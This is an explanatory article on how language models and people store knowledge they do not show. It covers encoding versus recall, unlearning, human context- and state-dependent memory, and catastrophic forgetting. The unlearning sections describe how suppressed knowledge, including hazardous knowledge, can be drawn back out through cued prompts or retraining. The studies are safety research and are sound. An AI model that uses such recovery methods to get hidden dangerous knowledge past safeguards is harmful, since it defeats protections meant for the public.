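# Context-dependent knowledge and selective unlearning in language models

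## What does it mean for a model to store knowledge that it does not show?

Context-dependent knowledge is knowledge that a learner can produce in some circumstances but not in others. A person may fail to recognise a colleague at the beach but recognise them at once in the office. Artificial neural networks behave similarly, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Selective unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. Both subjects are difficult to study because a model that fails to answer a question may lack the answer or may store it without producing it, and the failure looks the same either way.

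### Weights, training and the prompt

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model is a neural network, made of layers of connected simple units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. The NTIA, the United States agency for telecommunications policy, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

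Training sets them. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, developers run the network over real text and compare its prediction at each position with the word that actually follows. The comparison gives a number, the loss, which for language models is

$$L = -\log p(\text{correct next word}).$$

If the model gave the correct word a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave the word 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training algorithm then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

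$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Pre-training consists of repeating this over an enormous body of text. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

One of Jurafsky and Martin's sample sentences names Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*. To lower the loss on that sentence, training must make her name more probable after the words that precede it, which is all that storing the fact means at this stage. Lowering this loss does not require her name to become more probable after a differently worded question, though training on varied text tends to have that effect too.

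Fine-tuning continues training from the pre-trained weights on a smaller, chosen body of text. Developers use it to adapt a model to legal or medical writing, or to turn a model that predicts web text into one that answers questions. Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, or it can change how the model answers while leaving the old facts stored in its weights. The model's answers alone do not always show which has happened.

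*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), describes facts as distributed over many parameters and entangled with one another, so an edit aimed at one fact can damage unrelated ones. The weights contain no entry for Virginia Woolf that an engineer could look up and delete.

The prompt, the text that a user gives the model, changes the activity inside the network but not its weights. If a user pastes a stranger's biography into a prompt, the model will answer questions about the stranger correctly, but it won't in the next conversation unless the user pastes the biography again. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the knowledge in the weights parametric memory, the material in the prompt contextual memory, and the documents that surrounding software fetches external memory. Only closed-book questions,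 with no helpful text in the prompt, test what the weights hold. The prompt still affects the answers to those questions, because the model finds a stored fact more easily in some contexts than in others.

### Encoding and recall

Researchers use two terms from the psychology of human memory to distinguish storing knowledge from showing it. Encoding means storing a fact in a model's weights, whether or not the model can produce it when asked. Recall means producing a stored fact in response to a question or cue.

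Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured both encoding and recall in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test encoding, they gave a model the passage leading up to a fact, cut off just before the answer, and let the model finish the sentence. A second version kept the passage but ended it with a direct question. The model attempted each version eight times, and the fact counted as encoded if more than half of its gradable answers to either version were right. The test for recall was stricter. The model got four questions without the passage, two asking for the object of the fact and two asking for its subject, and it had to answer each of the four correctly more than half the time.

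GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts by this standard, yet they failed the recall test on 25–33% of facts when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Part of that gap arises because a model fails on a fact if it gets even one of four phrasings wrong. Still, a test of accuracy alone would have attributed many of those failures to missing knowledge. In the encoding test, a model can infer an answer it never stored from clues in the passage, which is why Calderon and colleagues screened out guessable facts and allowed no reasoning. The test can also miss a fact that is in the weights, because a lead-in that wasn't tried might have elicited it.

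### Three conditions behind one wrong answer

When a model answers a question wrongly, it may lack the knowledge. It may also have the knowledge stored but fail to recall it because the question does not bring it out. Or the knowledge may be stored and suppressed, meaning that some later change to the model stops it from expressing what its weights still hold.

Absence needs a stricter definition than "the model gets it wrong", and Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, supply one. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (It dates from 1948.) Imagine a second history in which the answer is 1949, and in which developers train a model and then unlearn the fact just as they did in the first. If the unlearning is complete, the final weights will not differ between the two histories in any way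 that depends on the answer. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, and the condition is

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition fits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. It also describes something that no one can observe directly in a large model, so every practical test approximates it.

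Unrecalled and suppressed knowledge both fail this condition, since the weights hold the fact in either case. They differ in their training history. A fact is unrecalled if training never taught the model to retrieve it when asked, or let that ability decay as a side effect of something else. It is suppressed if the model could retrieve it and somebody then trained the model to block that retrieval.

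Real models also fall between these descriptions. Shankar and colleagues describe a stage between suppression and true forgetting, which they call representation-level attenuation, where the internal traces of the knowledge have weakened but partial recovery may still be possible. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of how networks suppress features that share internal structure, likewise treats a small output, a recoverable readout and a weakened internal contribution as separate outcomes. Observing that a model produces nothing on a subject establishes only the first of these.

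### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, 100 villages each have a hall, and nothing else about a village reveals the year its hall opened. Three language models answer 100 questions about the opening years, each with four years to choose from. All three score 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

Call the models Blank, Cued and Muted. Blank never met a text about the halls. Cued learned about them from a local newspaper that always used the same formula, and it can complete the formula but cannot get from a quiz question to the year. Muted learned about them from many sources and used to score 95%, until its developers fine-tuned it to choose among the four years as if at random. (Had they trained it to choose wrong years it would score close to zero, and a score so far below chance would give away that it still held the right ones.)

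| Model | Plain questions | After the newspaper's wording | Other 50 halls, after retraining on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cued | 25% | 90% | 80% |
| Muted | 25% | 25% | 85% |

Suppose a tester puts the newspaper's formula in front of each question, stopping just before the year. Cued jumps to 90%. Blank stays at 25% because it doesn't have the knowledge. Muted also stays at 25%, but only because its developers happened to include newspaper-style text in the suppression training. A cue they hadn't trained against might have raised its score. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports such a case. Researchers had made a model unlearn facts about fictitious authors, then asked for an author's name and supplied the expected answer up to the name. The model filled in the correct name with high accuracy (a leakage score of 0.9), even though it had largely stopped producing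 such sentences unaided. A successful cue therefore proves that the knowledge is present but doesn't show whether anyone suppressed it. An unsuccessful cue proves little, since a different one might work.

The tester also fine-tunes each model on questions and correct answers about 50 of the halls, then asks it about the other 50. Blank learns the 50 years it was taught and still guesses about the rest. Muted recovers to 85% on the halls left out of the retraining, because suppression tends to be general. The developers' fine-tuning gave Muted something like a disposition to guess about any village hall, and training on 50 correct answers undoes that disposition for all 100. Cued also improves on the other halls, because the 50 examples teach it to use the newspaper's facts when it answers quiz questions.

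On 50 four-choice questions, scores from guessing typically vary by about 6 percentage points around 25%, so a score of 31% would be consistent with guessing, while 80% would be very unlikely. Deeb and Roger found a similar contrast in an actual model. Retraining raised the score of a model that had never learned a set of random birthdays to 31.2% at most. A model they had built to hide such birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back up to 83%.

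All of this assumes that learning some of the facts does not help a model infer the others. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) makes the same assumption about isolated facts, such as a state's capital. If the halls had opened in alphabetical order, Blank could learn the pattern from 50 of them and do well on the rest, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had already known the years.

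A flat score on the other 50 is harder to interpret than a rise. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people. When each person had a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the models reproduced the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, they answered 96.6%. The facts were in the weights in both cases. The 80% that the table gives Cued is therefore optimistic, and a real model like it might stay near chance and be mistaken for Blank. The test can also miss suppressed knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, recovering some facts might not recover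 the others.

### Taking knowledge out

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge, ideally as if that knowledge had never been in its training data. The forget set is the data whose influence is to go. The retain set is the data on which performance must hold up. In one of Deeb and Roger's experiments the forget set consisted of major events of the twentieth century with their years, and the retain set was educational text from the web. Shankar and colleagues write the goal as

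$$M_u \approx A(D \setminus D_f),$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full training data, $D_f$ the forget set and $M_u$ the unlearned model. Exact unlearning reaches this by retraining all or part of the model without the forget set. For a large model that could mean months of pre-training for each request, so most methods adjust the existing weights instead, often by raising the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. Unfortunately a high loss on the forget set is just what one would see from Muted.

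Whether hidden knowledge matters depends on why someone wants it gone. Individuals ask companies to delete personal data, and European law gives them a right to erasure. Copyright holders object when models reproduce their texts. Developers and governments worry about misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Shankar and colleagues judge suppression to be enough when someone trying to extract copied text can only send prompts. For hazardous knowledge they ask for true forgetting, because an adversary with a copy of the weights can retrain them. They find no existing method that reliably achieves such forgetting.

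Ablation means switching off or deleting part of a network, either to see what that part contributes or to remove its contribution. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) applies ablation to the changes that fine-tuning makes. The researchers fine-tuned a model on new facts, and its recall of old ones dropped. At intervals, they deleted the strongest direction in the accumulated weight change (about 15% of the change's squared size), tested the edited model, and then restored the direction. When the ordinary model got 34% of the new facts right, it recalled 73% of the old ones. An edited model with the same score on new facts recalled 88% of the old ones. Deleting part of an update cannot teach a model old facts, so the additional facts it recalled must have been in the weights throughout.

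A mixture of experts is a network in which a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Developers mostly use the design to save computation, because the network uses only a fraction of its weights for each word. The design also suggests a way to remove knowledge. If one expert held everything a model had learned about a subject, deleting that expert would remove the knowledge. Ordinary training does not ensure this separation, since the next-word loss does not penalise a network for spreading a subject over several experts.

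## Why can people recall something in one state and not in another?

People may forget something because their memory of it is damaged or because they cannot retrieve an intact memory, as Radulovic, Lee and Ortony explain in *State-Dependent Memory* (2018). A change of circumstances between learning and recall can prevent people from retrieving an intact memory.

Psychologists call memory context-dependent when recall depends on the person's surroundings, such as the room, and state-dependent when it depends on their internal condition, such as mood, arousal or the effect of a drug. The distinction isn't sharp, because a change in surroundings can also change a person's internal condition. Cold, deep water, for example, affects both what a diver sees and how the diver's body works.

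### Encoding specificity

In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed the principle of encoding specificity, which covers both cases. A person stores an event together with some of its surroundings and the meaning it had at the time, and a cue helps recall to the extent that it matches what the person stored. *Context-dependent memory in the real world* (2025) gives the example of a song that brings back the moments when it was playing in the background.

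As a result, a normally good cue can fail. Suppose someone studies the word "bank" printed next to "river". "Money" is usually a strong cue for "bank", but it may not help here because the person stored "bank" as the edge of a river.

The principle is impossible to refute if applied loosely, because one can explain any failed cue by saying that it didn't match. A fair test has to specify in advance what counts as a match. Experimenters usually do this by having people learn in one of two settings, then recall in either the same setting or the other.

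### Divers on land and underwater

The best-known test of this kind took place near Oban in Scotland. Godden and Baddeley (1975), in *Context-dependent memory in two natural environments*, asked sixteen amateur divers to learn lists of 36 unrelated words. A diver heard the list twice, either sitting at the water's edge or about 20 feet down, and then copied out some digits, which cleared the last few words from short-term memory. Four minutes later the diver wrote down as many words as possible, in the same place or the other one. Every diver went through all four combinations, on separate days. These are the average numbers of words recalled:

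| | Recall on land | Recall underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Learned underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

The size of the context effect is the average of the two matched scores minus the average of the two mismatched ones:

$$\frac{13.5 + 11.4}{2} - \frac{8.6 + 8.4}{2} \approx 4 \text{ words}.$$

If water only made learning or writing harder, it would lower a whole row or column of the table, and this difference would be zero.

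To test whether the disruption of getting into or out of the water might instead have caused the forgetting, Godden and Baddeley had another sixteen divers learn and recall words on land, with and without a swim and dive during the four-minute wait. The divers recalled 8.7 words after the dive and 8.4 without it. The researchers also acknowledged that they could not monitor whether divers underwater wrote words down too early, but such cheating would not explain why divers recalled words learned on land better on land.

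Textbooks have repeated the result for decades, but nobody had published a replication until Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, tested sixteen Dutch divers. He found no advantage for recalling words in the place where they were learned. The divers recalled words learned on land about equally well in either place, and recalled words learned underwater better on land. In an addendum, Murre (2022) accepted that he should have used a different statistical analysis. The corrected analysis showed an interaction between the place of learning and the place of recall (p = 0.017), but the pattern still differed from the one reported in the original study.

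The two experiments differed in several ways that could matter. Murre's divers sat in a heated indoor pool 180 centimetres deep while a television crew filmed them. They completed all four conditions in about an hour and a half, so earlier lists may have interfered with later ones. Even divers who recalled the words where they had learned them had to leave and come back first. A warm pool is arguably a smaller change from dry land than the sea off Oban, and Murre notes that pressure at depth may alter a diver's physiology. If it does, the original result partly reflected state-dependent memory.

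Many other experiments suggest that context effects exist but are usually much smaller than four words. Murre cites Smith and Vela's 2001 meta-analysis for a typical effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Standard deviations in the Oban experiment averaged a little over four words, so a typical effect there would have been about one word. Murre had calculated that sixteen divers were more than enough to detect an effect as large as the original, but they are far too few to detect the typical one reliably. His result is therefore stronger evidence against the size of the Oban effect than against context-dependent memory in general.

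Smith and Vela also found that the effect shrinks when people have other cues to rely on, or when they picture the original surroundings during the test. A student who has learned a subject by connecting its ideas should therefore be less affected by an unfamiliar exam hall than one who has memorised a list. In *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments* (2020), Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues had people study items in a virtual underwater world or on a virtual Mars. People recalled more when they were tested in the world where they had studied, and the benefit was larger for items they had judged relevant to that world. Surroundings seem to become useful cues when a person has connected them with the thing to be remembered, which may be why experiments that only change the room often find little effect.

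### Learning under a drug

Drugs allow sharper changes of state than a move from one room to another, because an experimenter can put an animal into a state, take it out and return it. In 1964 Overton reported that rats that had learned a response under a drug produced it again only when they were back under the drug. *State-dependent memory and its modulation by different brain areas and neurotransmitters* outlines the usual design, which has four groups because each animal gets either the drug or salt water before training, and either one before the test.

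If a drug only impaired learning or only impaired recall, animals given it during both training and testing would remember poorly. If they remember well, while animals trained on the drug and tested without it do not, they must have stored something during training that being on the drug again made available.

Drugs do not always make learning state-dependent. *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia* reports state-dependent learning with diazepam, a tranquilliser, but also describes an experiment in which mice trained on lorazepam, a related drug, did badly whether or not they received it again before the test. Those mice had probably never learned the task properly.

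According to *Post Traumatic Stress Disorder and Substance Use Disorder as Two Pathologies*, state dependence usually disrupts memory moderately but occasionally causes complete amnesia. Radulovic and colleagues cite an extreme case from 1937, in which Girden and Culler conditioned a reflex in dogs under curare, a paralysing drug, and could not elicit it at all once the dogs returned to their normal state.

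### How inhibition can hide a fear memory

Jovasevic, Corcoran and colleagues looked for the mechanism in mice in *GABAergic mechanisms regulated by miR-33 encode state-dependent fear* (2015). Nerve cells excite one another mainly through the chemical glutamate and inhibit one another through GABA. Some GABA receptors sit at synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to the next, and help balance excitation from moment to moment. Others sit outside the synapses, where they respond to GABA in the surrounding fluid and set a steady background level of inhibition.

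The researchers infused gaboxadol, a drug that activates the receptors outside the synapses, into the hippocampus, a brain region that mice and people need for remembering places and events. They then put the mice in a box and gave them a mild shock. Northwestern University's *How traumatic memories hide in the brain, and how to retrieve them* (2015) reports that the mice moved about freely when they returned to the box the next day without the drug. When they were given the drug again, they froze, a sign of fear.

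Jovasevic and colleagues also checked whether gaboxadol had simply dulled the mice. Treated mice reacted to the shock as strongly as untreated ones and learned normally to fear a tone that came with it. Only their memory of the box was affected. Returning to the drugged state did not restore memory with scopolamine, a drug that impairs memory in another way. Mice given scopolamine before both training and testing still froze less than untreated ones.

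The proposed explanation is that gaboxadol raises background inhibition in the hippocampus while the mouse is learning, so the experience activates the cortex, the brain's outer layer, less than usual and the regions beneath it more. The mouse would still store a memory of the box, but in a circuit that depends less on the cortex. Without the drug, the sight and smell of the box would set off the usual retrieval process, which does not reach this memory. When the drug restores the inhibition, the process that stored the memory could also retrieve it.

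The best evidence for a separate route comes from the retrosplenial cortex. Suppressing this region usually weakens a mouse's recall of a frightening place, but Jovasevic and colleagues found that it strengthened recall of fear learned under gaboxadol. The effect required the enzyme protein kinase C-βII and depended partly on miR-33, a small RNA molecule that regulates several proteins involved in GABA signalling.

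Meyer, Corcoran and colleagues, from the same laboratory, followed this up in *Neurobiological correlates of state-dependent context fear*. According to a summary of the findings by Radulovic and colleagues, under gaboxadol slow waves in the hippocampus and cortex grew stronger, faster rhythms weakened, and the two regions became less closely connected. This supports the idea of a distinct brain state, though confirmation from other laboratories would be stronger evidence.

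### Memories that no ordinary cue reaches

In the gaboxadol experiments, restoring the original state was enough to bring the memory back. In other experiments, mice did not recall a memory even in the place where they had formed it, but did recall it when researchers directly stimulated the cells that stored it.

These experiments build on an idea that the German scholar Richard Semon put forward in 1904. *What is memory?* (Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa, 2016) describes its modern form, in which learning activates a small group of brain cells and causes lasting changes in them, and a suitable cue later reactivates the cells. These changes are called an engram, and the cells that carry them are engram cells.

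To find those cells, researchers use a gene called *c-fos*, which switches on in nerve cells that have just been active. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* describes mice bred so that active nerve cells can also produce a light-sensitive protein. The antibiotic doxycycline blocks production of the protein, so researchers withdraw the drug during learning to let the cells active at that time produce it. Blue light delivered into the brain can make those cells fire days or weeks later.

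In 2015 Ryan and colleagues used this approach on mice with amnesia for a frightening place. The place no longer made the mice freeze, but shining light on the engram cells did. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) extends the finding to infantile amnesia, the normal loss of memories from early life. The researchers shocked 17-day-old mice in a box and tagged the cells that were active at the time. At 63 days old, the mice spent twelve minutes in a different box while the researchers switched the light on and off every three minutes. The mice showed no unusual freezing with the light off and froze significantly more with it on.

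The fear depended on what the mice had learned in infancy, not on the light alone. A comparison group had spent the same time in the first box without a shock and had just as many tagged cells, but light did not make them freeze. According to the same study, stimulation can also restore the forgotten memory permanently.

In mice with a condition resembling early Alzheimer's disease, Roy, Arons and colleagues likewise retrieved a lost memory by stimulating engram cells. *Optogenetics* interprets the memory loss as a failure of retrieval, not storage. However, freezing shows only that enough of the memory survives to produce fear. A mouse may freeze without recalling which box it was in or what happened there. These results also do not imply that every forgotten memory survives, since some traces may decay until nothing is left to reactivate.

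### From frightened mice to human trauma

The gaboxadol experiment falls well short of showing how people hide traumatic memories from consciousness, although Northwestern University presented it that way. The mice had received a mild shock and a drug, and freezing cannot show whether a mouse is conscious of a memory. Radulovic, who led the mouse research, and colleagues acknowledge that animal experiments cannot test the experience of remembering. They also say that nobody has yet developed a reliable animal model in which stress makes a memory state-dependent without a drug.

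They nevertheless propose state-dependent memory as an explanation of dissociative amnesia, the inability to recall important personal events, usually after trauma. Severe stress can shift the balance between excitation and inhibition in the brain, much as drugs do. Their example is a 60-year-old man who had rescued two relatives from a house fire fifteen years earlier. He spent two months in hospital soon after the fire, but his medical records from that stay did not mention it, and he later said he had not thought about it since. Nightmares and flashbacks began when he stopped taking clonazepam, a sedative that acts on GABA receptors. His family confirmed that the fire had happened.

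The timing fits the theory, but other explanations are possible. The man had inhaled smoke, had a history of epilepsy and took several drugs that act on the brain. His medical record omits the fire, but he might have recalled it if a doctor had asked. Sceptics of dissociative amnesia argue that people may not think about an event for years, may never have formed a memory of it, or may later "recover" a false one. In this case the fire was confirmed, so it was not wholly invented, but the other possibilities remain.

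### Amnesia between identities

In dissociative identity disorder, a person reports having two or more separate identities, each with its own way of perceiving and dealing with the world. Recurrent memory gaps are a core criterion for the diagnosis. *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (2021) distinguishes two-way amnesia, in which neither identity reports the other's memories, from one-way amnesia, in which only one does. If an identity is a state of mind, this amnesia looks like an extreme form of state-dependent memory. It would separate memories far more strictly than knowledge partitioning, in which healthy learners keep separate parcels of knowledge for separate contexts.

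*Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Huntjens et al., 2012) tested nine patients by measuring their response times instead of relying on what they reported. The patients responded to personal facts belonging to the identity under test, facts belonging to another identity, and irrelevant details. Personal information tends to slow people down because it catches their attention, and healthy volunteers slowed down only for their own facts. If the patients' amnesia were complete, facts from the other identity should have slowed them no more than irrelevant details did. But those facts did slow them down, even though the patients had reported no memory of them.

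One interpretation is that memory works normally across identities and the amnesia comes from how patients judge or describe what they remember. They need not be lying, because someone who believes an experience happened to another self may not acknowledge the memory as their own.

People who think the amnesia is real can answer that the reaction-time test does not measure deliberate recall. They can argue that slower responses are compatible with real amnesia, because a fact can catch a person's attention even when the person cannot deliberately bring it to mind. Radulovic and colleagues distinguish such unintended access from intentional recall, and they note that early theorists such as Pierre Janet already expected inaccessible memories to show up in feelings and behaviour. Some early experiments also fit this view, finding impaired memory between identities only when patients had to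 retrieve memories explicitly.

Later research weakens that defence. *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* reviews studies with more objective measures, in which knowledge carried over between identities on both explicit and implicit tests. This was true of neutral material and of material about sexual and physical abuse. These results are strong evidence against a complete barrier between identities, at least for the material tested. They are weaker evidence against a partial barrier, because state dependence is usually a matter of degree and a word about abuse differs from a patient's memory of being abused.

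Asking patients to recall freely, first in one identity and then in another, would test deliberate recall more directly. But the experimenter would have to rely only on the patient's answer, and a patient who does not accept a memory as their own may give the same answer as one who cannot retrieve it.

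## How can one learner keep separate knowledge for separate contexts?

The mice that learned under gaboxadol showed less of what they had learned once their state changed. People can also answer the same question differently when the context changes. Psychologists explain this by knowledge partitioning, in which a person uses each parcel of knowledge in its own context without consulting the others. It occurs even in experts.

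### Firefighters who contradicted themselves

Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict the spread of bushfires. Fire tends to spread with the wind and uphill, so a downhill wind opposes the effect of the slope. The fire may still spread uphill if the wind is light, but a strong wind can drive it downhill. The experts were usually accurate, but they made large errors when wind and slope had opposing effects.

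A second study presented identical physical conditions in two contexts. The fire was either one that firefighters had to control or a back-burn, which they light in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel. A fire's purpose doesn't affect how it spreads, but the experts expected the same fire to climb the slope against the wind if it was a back-burn and to run downhill with the wind if they had to control it. Novices' predictions did not depend on the context.

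The contradiction probably comes from the experts' experience on the job. Firefighters set back-burns only in light winds, when the slope tends to matter most, while most fires they have to control burn in strong winds. A separate rule of thumb for each kind of fire therefore works nearly all the time.

The experts gave the correct prediction in one of the two contexts, so their errors in the other do not show that they lacked the relevant knowledge. But a crude rule such as "follow the wind" could also have produced the correct prediction by luck, and nobody had controlled what the experts learned over their careers.

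### One curve learned as two halves

Lewandowsky, Kalish and Ngang (2002) therefore taught a version of the problem to people who were not experts. Participants learned how the speed of a fire on a slope depends on the speed of a downhill wind. The relationship is U-shaped because a light wind slows the fire's climb, but beyond the point where wind and slope balance, a stronger wind drives the fire downhill faster. Each training example had a label, which was "back-burn" for most examples from the falling half of the curve and "to-be-controlled" for most from the rising half.

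An invented curve shows what partitioning does here. Let $x$ be the wind speed and $y$ the speed of the fire, with

$$y = 20 + \frac{(x-10)^2}{10}.$$

The speed falls from 30 at $x = 0$ to 20 at $x = 10$, then climbs back to 30 at $x = 20$. Suppose a learner approximates each half by the straight line between its ends, using $y = 30 - x$ for back-burns and $y = 10 + x$ for fires to be controlled. For a wind of 15, it predicts a speed of 15 under the back-burn label and 25 under the label for fires to be controlled. The correct speed is 22.5 under both.

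The real participants also relied on the label. That alone would not prove that they kept the two halves of the curve separate, because the label might only have shifted their answers slightly, so the researchers compared them with people who had learned only one half. When participants who had learned both halves saw a wind speed that did not usually go with the label, they answered much as if they had never seen the other half. A tester who used only the back-burn label would have concluded that they had never learned how fires behave in strong winds.

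*Population of Linear Experts* (2004) turns this into a general model of how people learn such curves. The model assumes that people partition their knowledge whenever a task is complex.

### Why remembered examples do not explain it

Perhaps people only remember the examples they have seen and answer by analogy with the most similar ones. A new example would then resemble old ones with the same label, and the contradictions might arise without separate rules.

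Yang and Lewandowsky tested this idea with categories of shapes. In a simplified version of their design, each shape is a rectangle with a vertical bar inside it, and $d$ is the rectangle's height minus the bar's distance from the left edge. Shapes with $d$ between −100 and 100 belong to category A and all others to category B. During training, shapes near the lower limit are, say, green, and shapes near the upper limit are red. Half the shapes of each colour belong to each category, so colour indicates which limit is relevant but not which category is correct.

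A participant can get every training shape right with two partial rules: a green shape is A if $d$ is above −100, and a red shape is A if $d$ is below 100. The rules conflict at $d = 300$, where a green shape is A and a red shape is B. Many participants contradicted themselves in this way. *Context-Gated Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization* (2003) reports that their strategy in one context was unaffected by what they had shown they knew in the other.

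Yang and Lewandowsky (2004), in *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, then tried to reproduce the answers with two computer models. ALCOVE, an exemplar model, stores every training example with its category. It measures the similarity between a new item $x$ and a stored example $e$ as

$$s(x,e) = \exp\Big(-c\sum_i \alpha_i\,|x_i - e_i|\Big),$$

where $i$ runs over features such as height and colour, $\alpha_i$ is the attention paid to each feature, and $c$ sets how fast similarity fades. The stored examples then in effect vote for their categories, and similar ones count for more.

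ALCOVE could not match the people who partitioned. A green shape with $d = 300$ is far from every green example, and the examples closest to it in shape are red ones in category B. The model could give more weight to colour, but shape alone determined the category, so training probably did little to increase that weight.

ATRIUM, the model that succeeded, is a mixture of experts. It contains rules and a memory for examples, and a gate sets how much each contributes to an answer. Yang and Lewandowsky attribute its success to its assumption that people memorise how to classify an example along with the example. The green shape with $d = 300$ resembles other green shapes, which the model has learned to classify by the lower limit. The gate therefore selects that rule, which gives A however far the shape lies above the limit.

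Only some people partition their knowledge by context. In Yang and Lewandowsky's experiments, roughly a third of participants did so completely, while a slightly larger group applied both limits regardless of colour. In later experiments with the same layout, 14 of 100 participants partitioned completely and another 17 did so partially. Yang and Lee, in *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, likewise found that only some people's predictions of a target's position depended on context. A group average can therefore mislead, because a modest effect of context may come from a few people who contradict themselves completely, while many others are consistent.

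People also seem more likely to partition their knowledge when a task is hard. They did not do so when classifying plain rectangles, which they learned quickly, but some did once the researchers made the same task harder. This suggests that people split a problem to make it easier to learn.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

Another reason to keep knowledge separate in artificial networks is that training a network on a new task often ruins its performance on an earlier one. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in 1989 as catastrophic interference, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* attributes it to how these networks spread each piece of knowledge over many units, so that different pieces overlap.

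The effect can be shown with a single invented unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. One input is 1 whenever somebody asks a certain question. Of the other two, one is 1 in context A and the other is 1 in context B. The correct answer is 1 in context A and −1 in context B. All weights start at zero.

| Training | Question weight | A weight | B weight | Answer in A | Answer in B |
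|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| A and B alternating | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Training on B lowers the question weight, which reduces the answer in context A from 1 to 0.25 even though the unit was never trained to answer differently there. The unit has enough weights to get both contexts right, as the last row shows. It fails because training on B alone does nothing to preserve the answer in A. Some of what the unit learned about A survives, since the A weight is still 0.5.

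The same calculation works approximately for a network of any size. In the notation used earlier for training, a small step that lowers the loss on task B changes the loss on task A by about

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B.$$

The product is the sum, over all weights, of the two tasks' slopes multiplied together. If the tasks mostly pull their shared weights in opposite directions, the product is negative and the loss on A rises. If they pull the same way, training on B also improves A, which is called transfer. If they use entirely different weights, the product is zero and neither task affects the other.

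*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) notes that mixing data from all the tasks prevents the forgetting, as in the last row of the table. That requires keeping the old data and training on it again. The method introduced there, elastic weight consolidation, instead makes important weights hard to move. While the network learns task B, training minimises

$$L_B + c\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2,$$

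where $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the earlier tasks, $\Omega_i$ estimates how much those tasks depend on it, and $c$ sets the strength of the protection. Synaptic intelligence, a related method, estimates the importance of each weight during training instead of afterwards.

### Giving each task its own units

Protecting weights becomes harder as tasks accumulate, because fewer weights remain free to change. Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018), in *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, added a second form of protection. For each task, they picked a separate random 80% of the units in the network's hidden layers, which lie between input and output, and set the activity of those units to zero whenever they trained or tested the network on that task.

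Any two tasks then have little in common. Each unit has a 20% chance of being active in one task and the same chance in the other, so the tasks share

$$0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$$

of the units. A weight between two gated layers plays a part only if the units at both ends are active, so each task uses 4% of those weights. Two tasks share

$$0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.16\%$$

of them. The network for the main experiment had two hidden layers of 2,000 units, with 4 million weights between them. Each task used about 160,000 of these weights, and any two tasks shared about 6,400.

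That experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Each new task scrambled the pixels of every picture in a new way, and the network had to go on naming the digits. A second experiment split photographs of 1,000 kinds of object into 100 tasks of ten kinds each, with the same ten outputs standing for different objects in each task. These are the average accuracies over all 100 tasks, with synaptic intelligence as the protection for weights:

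| Method | Scrambled digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| Weight protection | 82.3% | 12.3% |
| Gating | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| Weight protection and a task label | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| Weight protection and gating | 95.4% | 50.7% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either set. With only one task to learn, the network reached 98.5% on the digits and an average of 56.5% on the photographs. Gating and weight protection together therefore came close to the best these networks could do.

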